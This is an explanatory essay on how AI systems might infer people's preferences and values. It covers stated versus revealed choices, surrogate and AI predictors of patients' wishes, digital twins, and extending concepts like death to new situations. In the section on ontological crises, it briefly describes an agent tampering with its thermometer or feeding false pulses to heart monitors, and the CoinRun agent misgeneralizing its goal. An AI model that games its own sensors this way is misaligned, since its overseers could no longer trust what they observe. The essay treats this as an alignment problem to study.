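The new lotteries were also very similar to the old ones. For some, the researchers only multiplied the prizes by ten or changed the numbers slightly. Such a test clearly favors choices. The main advantage of statements is that they can cover situations unlike any the person has faced, and that hardly matters here. A fairer comparison for novel situations would use the lottery choices and the written instructions to predict something else, such as whether the same people would accept a risky operation. Ellis and Huang leave for future research the cases in which words and choices might differ because people are impatient or want to look good. They note that the person's true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

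The finding that two choices can be enough suggests a practical compromise. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) proposes that an AI agent show its user a list of pairs of options, one safer and one riskier in each, and gradually change the risk until the user finds it acceptable. For example, a travel assistant could ask a traveller whether she would accept a 5% chance of missing a connection if it saved her £50, then ask about 10% and 20%. She doesn't have to describe her attitude to risk, and the assistant can ask about connections she has never booked.

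Her answers are still hypothetical, though, because she doesn't miss any flights by giving them. Researchers who study prices can ask people outright what they would pay or infer it from hypothetical choices between products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the choices overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than the direct answers did, although many marketing textbooks recommend using choices because they resemble shopping. Presenting a question as a choice evidently doesn't make people answer as if they had to live with the result.

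### Ranking posts by clicks or by answers

Social media companies have relied on people's choices at a much larger scale. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, repost or stay on a post for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

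The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of posts for each user, the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The users saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If the post was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to one side.

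Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. Compared with the most recent posts, the algorithm's selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards people on the opposite political side to the reader (by 0.24). It also left readers feeling worse about that side. Users said they liked the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (by 0.06) but its political posts less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

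The researchers then built a third selection from the same posts, about twenty per user. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's.

As a side effect, users saw fewer posts from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. They saw less hostility towards their own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new selection and the algorithm's did not differ significantly in their effect on how users felt about either side. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and it was more pleasant partly because it showed fewer posts from their opponents.

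Milli and colleagues at first broke ties between posts at random. In another version, they broke ties in favour of posts that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without giving users more posts from their own side. But it added a judgment about what is good for public debate, which users had not expressed in their ratings.

The study has several limits. A pool of twenty posts is small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so it may have included few polite posts from opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated posts only once, so we don't know whether they would have been more satisfied after a year of the feed they asked for.

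The lottery experiment and the Twitter study seem to favour opposite sources, but they used different standards. Ellis and Huang treated later choices as the correct answer. Milli and colleagues used what people said because they were concerned that clicks are too impulsive to show what people value. Ratings of anger and happiness give some independent support for distrusting clicks, though these are also things people said. Neither study could show which source deserves authority when they conflict, because each used one source to judge the other.

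### Respecting both

The philosopher Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting a person means giving weight to both her choices and her preferences, so we shouldn't go by either one alone. He uses "preference" to mean her overall judgment of which option is better, whether or not she acts on it.

Suppose a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake. Her colleague has good reason to intervene, since she doesn't want to eat meat. Grill still thinks it would be somewhat disrespectful for him to take the wrap off her tray and replace it. To show that choices matter by themselves, Grill imagines that she picks one of two hummus wraps without caring which she gets. Swapping them would be disrespectful even though it wouldn't go against any preference she has about the food.

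A person's preferences can also matter when she makes no choice. Grill considers a hiker who always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones. Her friends are lending her a jacket, and she assumes the decision is theirs. Grill thinks they have some reason to lend her a fashionable one, even if a windproof one would keep her warmer.

Grill gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences. To find them, he takes the preferences that matter in a situation and drops as few as possible, counting stronger ones for more, until the rest could all be satisfied together. In one of his cases, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge because he believes it is the only way to save his family. His wish to save them drops out because he can't save them even if he gets across, while his wish to stay alive remains. Grill concludes that there is reason to turn him back.

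This method stays closer to the actual person than an ideal adviser does, because it removes preferences but never adds any. For the same reason, it can't help much in a new situation. If Ruth has no preference about the overnight novel, the method has nothing to keep or remove, and an AI would first have to derive a preference from her other values, as de Font-Reaulx proposes. Grill also doubts that choices and preferences can be balanced in a principled way when they conflict. But his view explains why an assistant that knows Ruth wants to read still shouldn't cut off her video halfway through. It could ask her beforehand whether to switch off autoplay.

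The economist Robert Sugden would give choices more authority than this. He accepts that people's choices often don't fit any consistent set of preferences, but thinks public policy should respect those choices anyway. In his view, most people most of the time identify with the self that acts and buys things rather than the self that makes plans. Grill replies that a person deciding which self to identify with is already reflecting, and so knows that many of her choices were mistakes.

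### Which choices to discount

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge what is good for people by their choices while allowing for their mistakes. In a version that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2009, an economist records what a person chose and the conditions she chose in, such as the order of the options or which one was the default. Roughly, option A counts as better for her than option B if she never picks B when both are available, whatever the conditions.

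If Ruth watches videos when autoplay is on but reads when her phone is in another room, her choices don't show which she prefers. An economist can leave the question open or discount some of the evenings. Discounting a choice might be justified if she misunderstood her options, but it is harder to say whether autoplay justifies it. An economist who thinks autoplay exploits her tiredness will discount the evenings with videos, but not one who thinks it only saves her pressing a button.

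In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or correct choices for bias, need a view about what counts as a distortion, which the choices alone can't supply. The objection is sound, but excluding or correcting choices can still be useful, because people who disagree about much else would discount a purchase made by someone who misread the price. An AI could also use the warning signs that Beshears and colleagues list, such as passive choice and marketing, to decide when to check with a person, without assuming that every choice made under these conditions was a mistake.

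### Learning the reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that debating which preferences to use misses a deeper problem. AI developers commonly assume that preferences represent human values well enough and that an AI should try to satisfy them. According to the paper, however, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and with the context. A person may also have no fixed rate at which she would trade one value for another. If Ruth can't say how much time near her sister she would give up for a better career, a system that assigns a number to each has made up the comparison.

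They propose that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would try to do what a good assistant does. For the traveller in Melbourne, this would probably include mentioning the long layover before buying a non-refundable ticket, whatever he had said or booked before. Such a standard is especially useful in a new situation because it doesn't depend on a record of similar ones. But the assistant still needs evidence about him to judge whether he would rather have the layover or pay £300 more, so preferences remain important even if satisfying them is no longer the whole aim.

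Like de Font-Reaulx, Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking doesn't show whether she does so out of ambition or because of pressure from others. Written principles can be just as uninformative. If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle "be helpful" is compatible with giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Edelman and colleagues propose representing what a person cares about with *thick models of value*, which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, so that an AI could apply it in new situations and tell it apart from a craving or a slogan.

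In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. The interviewer asks people what they would consider when choosing how to respond to her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. If it asked only for a position, many people would answer "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People who disagree about abortion might still agree on some of these considerations, and their answers could also guide an AI talking to someone who faces a different decision.

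Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The interviews also rely on what people say, so a participant may give the answer that sounds best or accept a suggestion from the language model. And any rule for separating values from cravings involves a view about what people should care about, which is the objection Edelman and colleagues made to the economists. They accept this and argue that taking a stance on the form values have is better than treating every click or sentence as equally good evidence.

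Reasons do have a practical advantage over bare preferences, because an observer can check them against choices in other parts of a person's life. If Ruth says she reads for the quiet attention, we would expect her to turn off her phone on walks, or at least to be glad when it runs out of battery. If she never does anything like that but always looks up how a series ends, she may care more about knowing the stories. Those habits would be useful evidence about the overnight novel, even though she has never chosen or rejected anything like it.

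### Matching the source to the situation

An AI should give more weight to what a person does than to what she says when she makes a choice often, soon sees the results, and nobody profits by distracting her. A commuter's usual routes are probably a better guide than her description of the ideal route, and the lottery experiment suggests that an AI may need to see only a few well-chosen examples. The AI should still follow an explicit instruction to do something different, since she may be trying to change a habit.

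What a person says at a calm moment deserves more weight when someone else profits from her impulses, or when the benefits of a choice come late. Ruth's assistant could ask her on Sunday how she wants to spend the week's evenings, and ask a month later whether she is glad she spent them that way. If she keeps overriding the plan, the assistant should consider that the plan may have been wrong, perhaps because she is too tired to read after work. When the arrangement affects other people, as a social media feed does, her satisfaction is not enough to justify it.

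When a situation is new to her but she can understand it, as with the overnight novel or the ventilator, the assistant has little choice but to ask her. The studies of what people say they would pay suggest trusting the direction of her answer more than its strength, especially if the option is expensive. The assistant should ask for her reasons, put the question in more than one way, and look for past choices that bear on those reasons. A small trial would be better still, if possible, because she would then experience some of the consequences of her choice.

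If a person can't understand the outcome at all, or her answer reverses whenever the question is reworded, neither her words nor her choices give the AI much evidence of what she would value. The AI can record that she said yes, but it shouldn't treat that answer as permission to do something she can't undo.

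## How well can relatives or AI models predict a person's judgment in a new situation?

Hospitals already ask people to extrapolate someone else's values to situations that person may never have been in. When a patient is in a coma, for example, her doctors may have to decide within hours whether to put her on a ventilator. Most people don't leave written instructions for this, called an advance directive, and those who do often end up with an illness their directive doesn't cover. In most American states, doctors then turn to a relative, who must try to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as *substituted judgment*.

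### What relatives get right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a relative predicted her wishes correctly, so they put hypothetical cases to people who can still answer. In one case, a woman imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. She says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and her husband separately predicts her answer.

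*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies that used this method. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Those the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would have picked, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

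Advance care planning doesn't seem to help partners predict each other's wishes much either. *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which people who had taken part in such planning were not significantly better at reporting what their partners wanted. Couples who had talked about the end of life were less likely to say they didn't know, so these conversations may increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. If a directive covers the patient's situation, her husband doesn't have to guess, but drawing one up doesn't appear to help him predict what she would want in other situations.

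One reason may be that people assume their partners are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they did themselves. This is a reasonable guess for couples who agree about most things, but it fails when they disagree, which is when knowing the patient should help most.

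Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, so surrogates were not measurably more accurate despite knowing the patient. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, since surrogates scored ten percentage points above their overall average. The researchers also had to interpret vague phrases such as "unlikely" to apply the rule.

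The rule and the surrogates may make different mistakes, though. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule will always be wrong about someone who would want to be kept alive, but a wife who knows that her husband believes in prolonging life under any circumstances can predict his choice correctly.

These scores also measure agreement with what people say about conditions that many of them have never had. The dialysis and colostomy studies showed that people can misjudge how such a life would feel, so a surrogate could score 100% by correctly predicting a person's mistaken answers.

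### From similar patients to one patient's own words

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. For example, a doctor might learn from the model that 90% of well-educated men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease.

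The first working version appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than the participants' own partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

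Even for resuscitation, it isn't obvious what a model should predict. A BMJ blog post by researchers planning such a tool lists several candidates, including the instruction in the patient's record, the one she would have wanted, and the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking it over. A model trained on old records might learn to predict what doctors tend to write down.

A common objection to predicting a patient's choices from her race, age or income is that decisions about her should reflect her own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the worry that such predictions threaten her autonomy. Two women who matched on all three would get the same prediction even if one had told her friends for years that she wanted every possible treatment.

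*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model further on material from the individual patient, such as her emails, health records, answers to questionnaires and choices between hypothetical treatments. The paper describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on similar women might predict that she would not, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would. Earp and colleagues also want the system to estimate how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

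They had not built this system when they proposed it, and later tests cover only parts of the idea. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. GPT-4 then predicted the patient's answers to 20 more questions with about 70% accuracy. With only five sample answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer, and the new questions used the same features as the sample questions.

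Showing a language model a person's earlier answers doesn't always help it predict later ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Seeing 20 of someone's choices barely improved the language models' predictions of that person's later choices, if at all. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision, so the 20 choices contained useful information about the person that the language models didn't use.

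National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and the developers' early prototype. But this figure means little without a baseline, because Shalowitz and colleagues' rule scored 78.5% on easy cases without any information about the patient.

### Consent, authenticity and the pull of the average

Someone has to decide whether an AI model may read S's private emails. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that people should ideally give permission while they still can. Otherwise, a relative could consent for them, or the model could use only what the person had posted publicly. A hospital could also run the model on its own computers so that the emails never leave the building.

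Public posts may be poor evidence, because people often post the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that people also polish their answers in ordinary advance care planning, perhaps by stressing family or religion and playing down a wish for independence. This is probably true, but it means that both methods share the problem, and a model that learns from such statements will predict the preferences people want others to see.

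Starke and Jox, critics who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, worry that a personalised model could default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing could resolve. This failure would most harm people with unusual values, who also most need a personalised predictor.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such a predictor faces a dilemma. If S wrote in an email that she would never want tube feeding, her family could read the email themselves. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model can't learn her wishes from her writing. But much of what people leave behind falls between these cases. S might have written hundreds of messages about independence, religion and her grandmother's last years, none of them decisive, and a model could consider them together. The family would still need to check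 the passages the model relied on.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that avoids some of these difficulties. The system could draft an advance directive while the person is healthy, and she could correct it. Her corrections would also show how often its predictions are wrong, which nobody can check with a patient who never regains consciousness.

### Simulating a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested personalised predictions outside medicine, on a much larger scale, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Participants also took surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. A language model received information about each participant and answered the questions as that person.

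An early version from 2024 became known for an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was not the share of answers the model got right. It was the model's accuracy divided by how accurately participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A revised version of the study, using Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

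| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing a method's accuracy by people's own consistency (79.5%) makes weak methods look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, but would score 75% on that scale. Measuring improvement over the 59.3% baseline is more informative. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

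A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than her retest consistency, although people often treat that consistency as a ceiling on the grounds that no model can know someone better than she knows herself. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question nine times in ten, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat it and seem more consistent than they are.

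In an unfamiliar situation, a person's own answers may vary much more. If Ruth would accept the overnight memory of a novel on 60% of days, the best advance prediction would be right only 60% of the time, however much the predictor knew about her past, unless it could account for her mood. A low score may therefore mean that the model is poor or that Ruth has no settled preference, and asking her again is one way to tell the difference.

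Park and two of his co-authors later founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, which is a reason to want independent tests.

### Questions unlike the ones the model has seen

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with the twin's.

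An AI twin, a model given 500 of a person's answers, was scored as 1 minus its average miss as a share of the scale. The average twin scored 0.748, a miss of about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. With no information about the person, the model scored 0.734, while random answers scored 0.629. Most of the 500 answers apparently did almost nothing to bring the predictions closer to people's real answers.

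The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, a demographic model might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. Both methods miss by one point each time, but the twins put the two people in the right order. Across the studies, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 is still far too weak for deciding what one patient would want.

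Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated, which is the kind of fallback Starke and Jox feared. The twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people and for political moderates. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily than their human counterparts did, so an AI that used such twins to find out how people feel about AI would get too favourable an answer.

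Park and colleagues' simulations based on interviews and surveys did better on this point, matching the person's answer 73% of the time and the model's generic answer 64% of the time. Their accuracy varied less with income and education than the accuracy of simulations based on demographics, but more with religious attendance.

The two studies used different models, information and measures, so several things could explain the disagreement. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues asked questions closer to the information the model had been given. For instance, when the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, that information could include her survey answer about sex between young teenagers. They removed questions that nearly duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about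 another four in ten.

The advantage disappeared in Park and colleagues' games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations may have done poorly because the games were unlike the interview, or because people's descriptions of themselves don't reveal what they do when money is at stake. The simulated players also tended to maximise their earnings more than real people did.

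A model may also do well on a familiar experiment because its training data included the results. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. Success on published questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict a person's judgment in a situation nobody has written about.

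So accuracy seems to fall as questions become less like the information the model was given, though neither study isolates this effect. A better test would reduce that similarity gradually while keeping the same people and model. It would also include outcomes that are new but bad for ordinary reasons, such as the collapse of every food supply on Earth. A model that predicts Ruth's taste in luxury goods badly might still predict her judgment of these outcomes correctly, if it can derive one value from another as de Font-Reaulx proposes.

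### The earlier self or the present one

Even with a perfect predictor, someone would have to decide whose wishes it should predict. In 1991, the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture again and again, loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's.

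Suppose Margo now catches pneumonia. With a perfect predictor, her doctors could learn that the earlier Margo would refuse antibiotics and that the present Margo will happily take the pills and go back to her painting. They still wouldn't know whether to give her the antibiotics.

Dworkin thought they should follow the earlier Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is good by one's own standards. Only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole. If she thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it, treating the pneumonia harms her by her own standards, however much she enjoys the extra years.

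Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that this would let a contented patient die because of fears she had when she was healthy. People who sign such documents may know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't revise their instructions once they find out. Many people also care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposed. Dresser thought that Margo's present interest in a life she enjoys should count for more.

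Better information could answer part of Dresser's objection. A woman might nurse her own mother through Alzheimer's, see that she was often happy, and still sign a directive refusing treatment. Her refusal would then rest on a value rather than a mistaken forecast, and Dworkin's argument is strongest in such a case. But following the directive would still require doctors to withhold a simple treatment from someone who is enjoying her life and has no idea why.

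In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's assumption that people like Margo have lost the capacity to value things. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still care about something and think it important, even if they need help to act on it. If Margo believes that her paintings matter, and is upset when one turns out badly, her present wishes express values as well as tastes.

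The personalised predictor is designed to estimate what patients wanted when they could last decide for themselves, so it favours the earlier self. Earp and colleagues add that the patient's current attitudes may deserve weight in their own right, but a model trained on old emails won't reveal them. Someone has to spend time with Margo to learn hers. People could also state in an advance directive which self their doctors should follow. But the earlier self would be making that choice, so anyone who agrees with Dresser has little reason to treat it as final.

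## What happens when the concepts a value is stated in no longer fit?

Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether doctors should let Margo die, but both knew what would count as her death. In some new situations, people can't apply a value because they no longer know what the words it is stated in cover. Suppose a hospital has told an AI system to prevent deaths. The hospital then acquires machines that can stop a patient's brain for a year and restart it, partly rebuild a ruined brain, or run a copy of a mind on a computer. The staff still want to prevent deaths, but they may not agree on which of these patients have died.

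### Features that used to go together

Franklin and colleagues also use death as their example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and a person whose heart had stopped also never responded again and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest the surgeons for causing many deaths. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and that definition would also have to change if somebody learned to reconstruct brains.

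The hospital's new machines would separate the features further:

| | Heart stops | Brain stops | Someone wakes up | Memories survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heart transplant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brain paused for a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruined brain partly rebuilt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Mind copied, original destroyed | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a computer | Yes |

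Someone who learned the word "death" from ordinary deaths never had to say which of these features mattered. More facts may not help, because the staff could know everything about a paused patient's physical condition and still not know whether an instruction to prevent deaths forbids pausing him.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on inferring what irrational people want, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when circumstances change so much that existing definitions and concepts stop working. Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, think it can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. Repairing a concept after this happens is called concept extrapolation, and the repair should keep as much of the old meaning as possible.

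### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Researchers first studied the problem in a more abstract form. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, its model of what the world contains. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

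The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as the reading on a thermometer. De Blanc rejected this because the builders care about the room's temperature, and an agent whose goal refers only to the reading may tamper with the thermometer. The hospital's AI could similarly make dead patients appear alive by feeding a false pulse to the heart monitors.

De Blanc's own method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one:

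U′(n) = Σ φ(o|n) U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of an old state *o*, φ(o|n) is the probability that the new state *n* corresponds to *o*, and the sum is over all old states. A program looks for the φ, and a second translation from old states to new ones, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. The two models should make the same predictions about what each action will do and what the agent will then observe.

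He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It divided the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

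But if the goal had been to stand on the second square, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the new second square. By the same method, an agent might count a paused patient as half dead. The agent could plan with that number, but the number would come from how closely the patient's condition behaves like death in the old model, not from why people mind death. De Blanc also assumed that the agent's possible actions stay the same, but a hospital that can restart a brain has gained a new action. He described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggested that researchers study how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

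### One successor or several

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes cases ranging from concepts that still fit to concepts that split. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. Physicists had to revise the concept of energy after relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. The everyday idea of heat has at least two successors, which are temperature as physicists define it and how hot something feels. The two can differ, as when a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

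The concept of death seems to split into more than one, as the old concept of heat split into temperature and quantity of heat. One sense of death is the end of activity in a particular brain, and another is the loss of a person's memories and character. If a hospital copies a patient's mind and then destroys his original brain, he has died in the first sense but perhaps not in the second.

Armstrong thinks people have sometimes extended moral concepts well. For example, he traces a fairly direct line from the claim that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote it did not intend. But we judge this extension a success partly because we hold the values it led to. The judgment may still be right, but our approval isn't independent evidence that the method works.

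### A coin at the end of every level

At Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation, researchers began with image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. In one task, every smiling face had "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had "sad". A classifier could score perfectly by using either the face or the word, so the training data didn't show which one it should use. The two gave different answers only when they conflicted, as in a picture of a smiling face with "sad" written on it. Armstrong wanted the system to detect such mismatches and produce both interpretations.

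Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to a computer game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. The earlier *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end may run past it when it is somewhere else. The new experiment went like this:

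1. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.
2. It then explored 50 levels where the coin could be anywhere, and saved images from the first 50 moments of each. It received no reward there.
3. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end or for getting the coin.
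4. The system could show a person one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis. The person would pick the one with the coin.
5. The agent practised on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

The researchers then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
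| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the hypothesis | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than the random one, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin. However, it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels and, unlike the standard agent, it had practised on the new kind of level. ACE is proprietary and the paper describes it only in outline, so outsiders can't easily check how it found exactly the right two hypotheses.

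A simpler way to fix this particular failure is to vary the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin's position varied over the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to go for it anywhere. But designers can do this only if they know beforehand which features that occur together in training may later occur apart. In 1900, for example, nobody could have trained a machine on patients whose hearts had been stopped for an operation and who went home the next week.

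The person in step 4 also had an easy job, because she already knew that the game was about the coin. The hospital's AI could produce two hypotheses about death, that it is the brain stopping or that it is never waking up, and ask the staff whether a paused patient is dead, since the answer would distinguish the two hypotheses. This would be a good question, but the staff might not have an answer.

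### Noticing, selecting and weighing

In 2026 Armstrong set out a research programme on *value generalisation*, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before. He distinguishes three ways a system might extend a concept. In naive generalisation, it applies the concept unchanged, so a system trained to identify death by a stopped heart counts every paused patient as dead. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and correct it, for example by labelling paused patients as alive. In explicit generalisation, the system itself works out how to extend the concept, as people do, and does not need constant correction.

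He thinks values need separate treatment because an AI can't test the concepts in them against the world, as it can with factual concepts. If a factual concept leads to bad predictions, the AI can revise it or drop it, as physicists dropped the ether. But no observation will show the hospital's AI that it has the wrong idea of death, and it can't drop the concept, because its instruction to prevent deaths would then mean nothing.

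Armstrong's account of how people extend values has three steps, and he wants an AI to follow them:

1. Notice that the case is unfamiliar in a way that could matter. A patient with a new brand of pacemaker is unfamiliar too, but nobody needs to rethink death because of him.
2. Find the concepts that bear on it. For the paused patient, these might include whether he will wake, whether he agreed to the pause, and what his children will miss in the meantime.
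3. Weigh these concepts and reach a verdict.

Armstrong thinks language models are already good at the third step if somebody gives them the right concepts. He doubts they can do the first two, which he believes people do largely without words. Here he draws on Gary Klein's research on fire commanders and other experts. The first step would be useful even on its own, since a system that recognised an unfamiliar case could at least stop.

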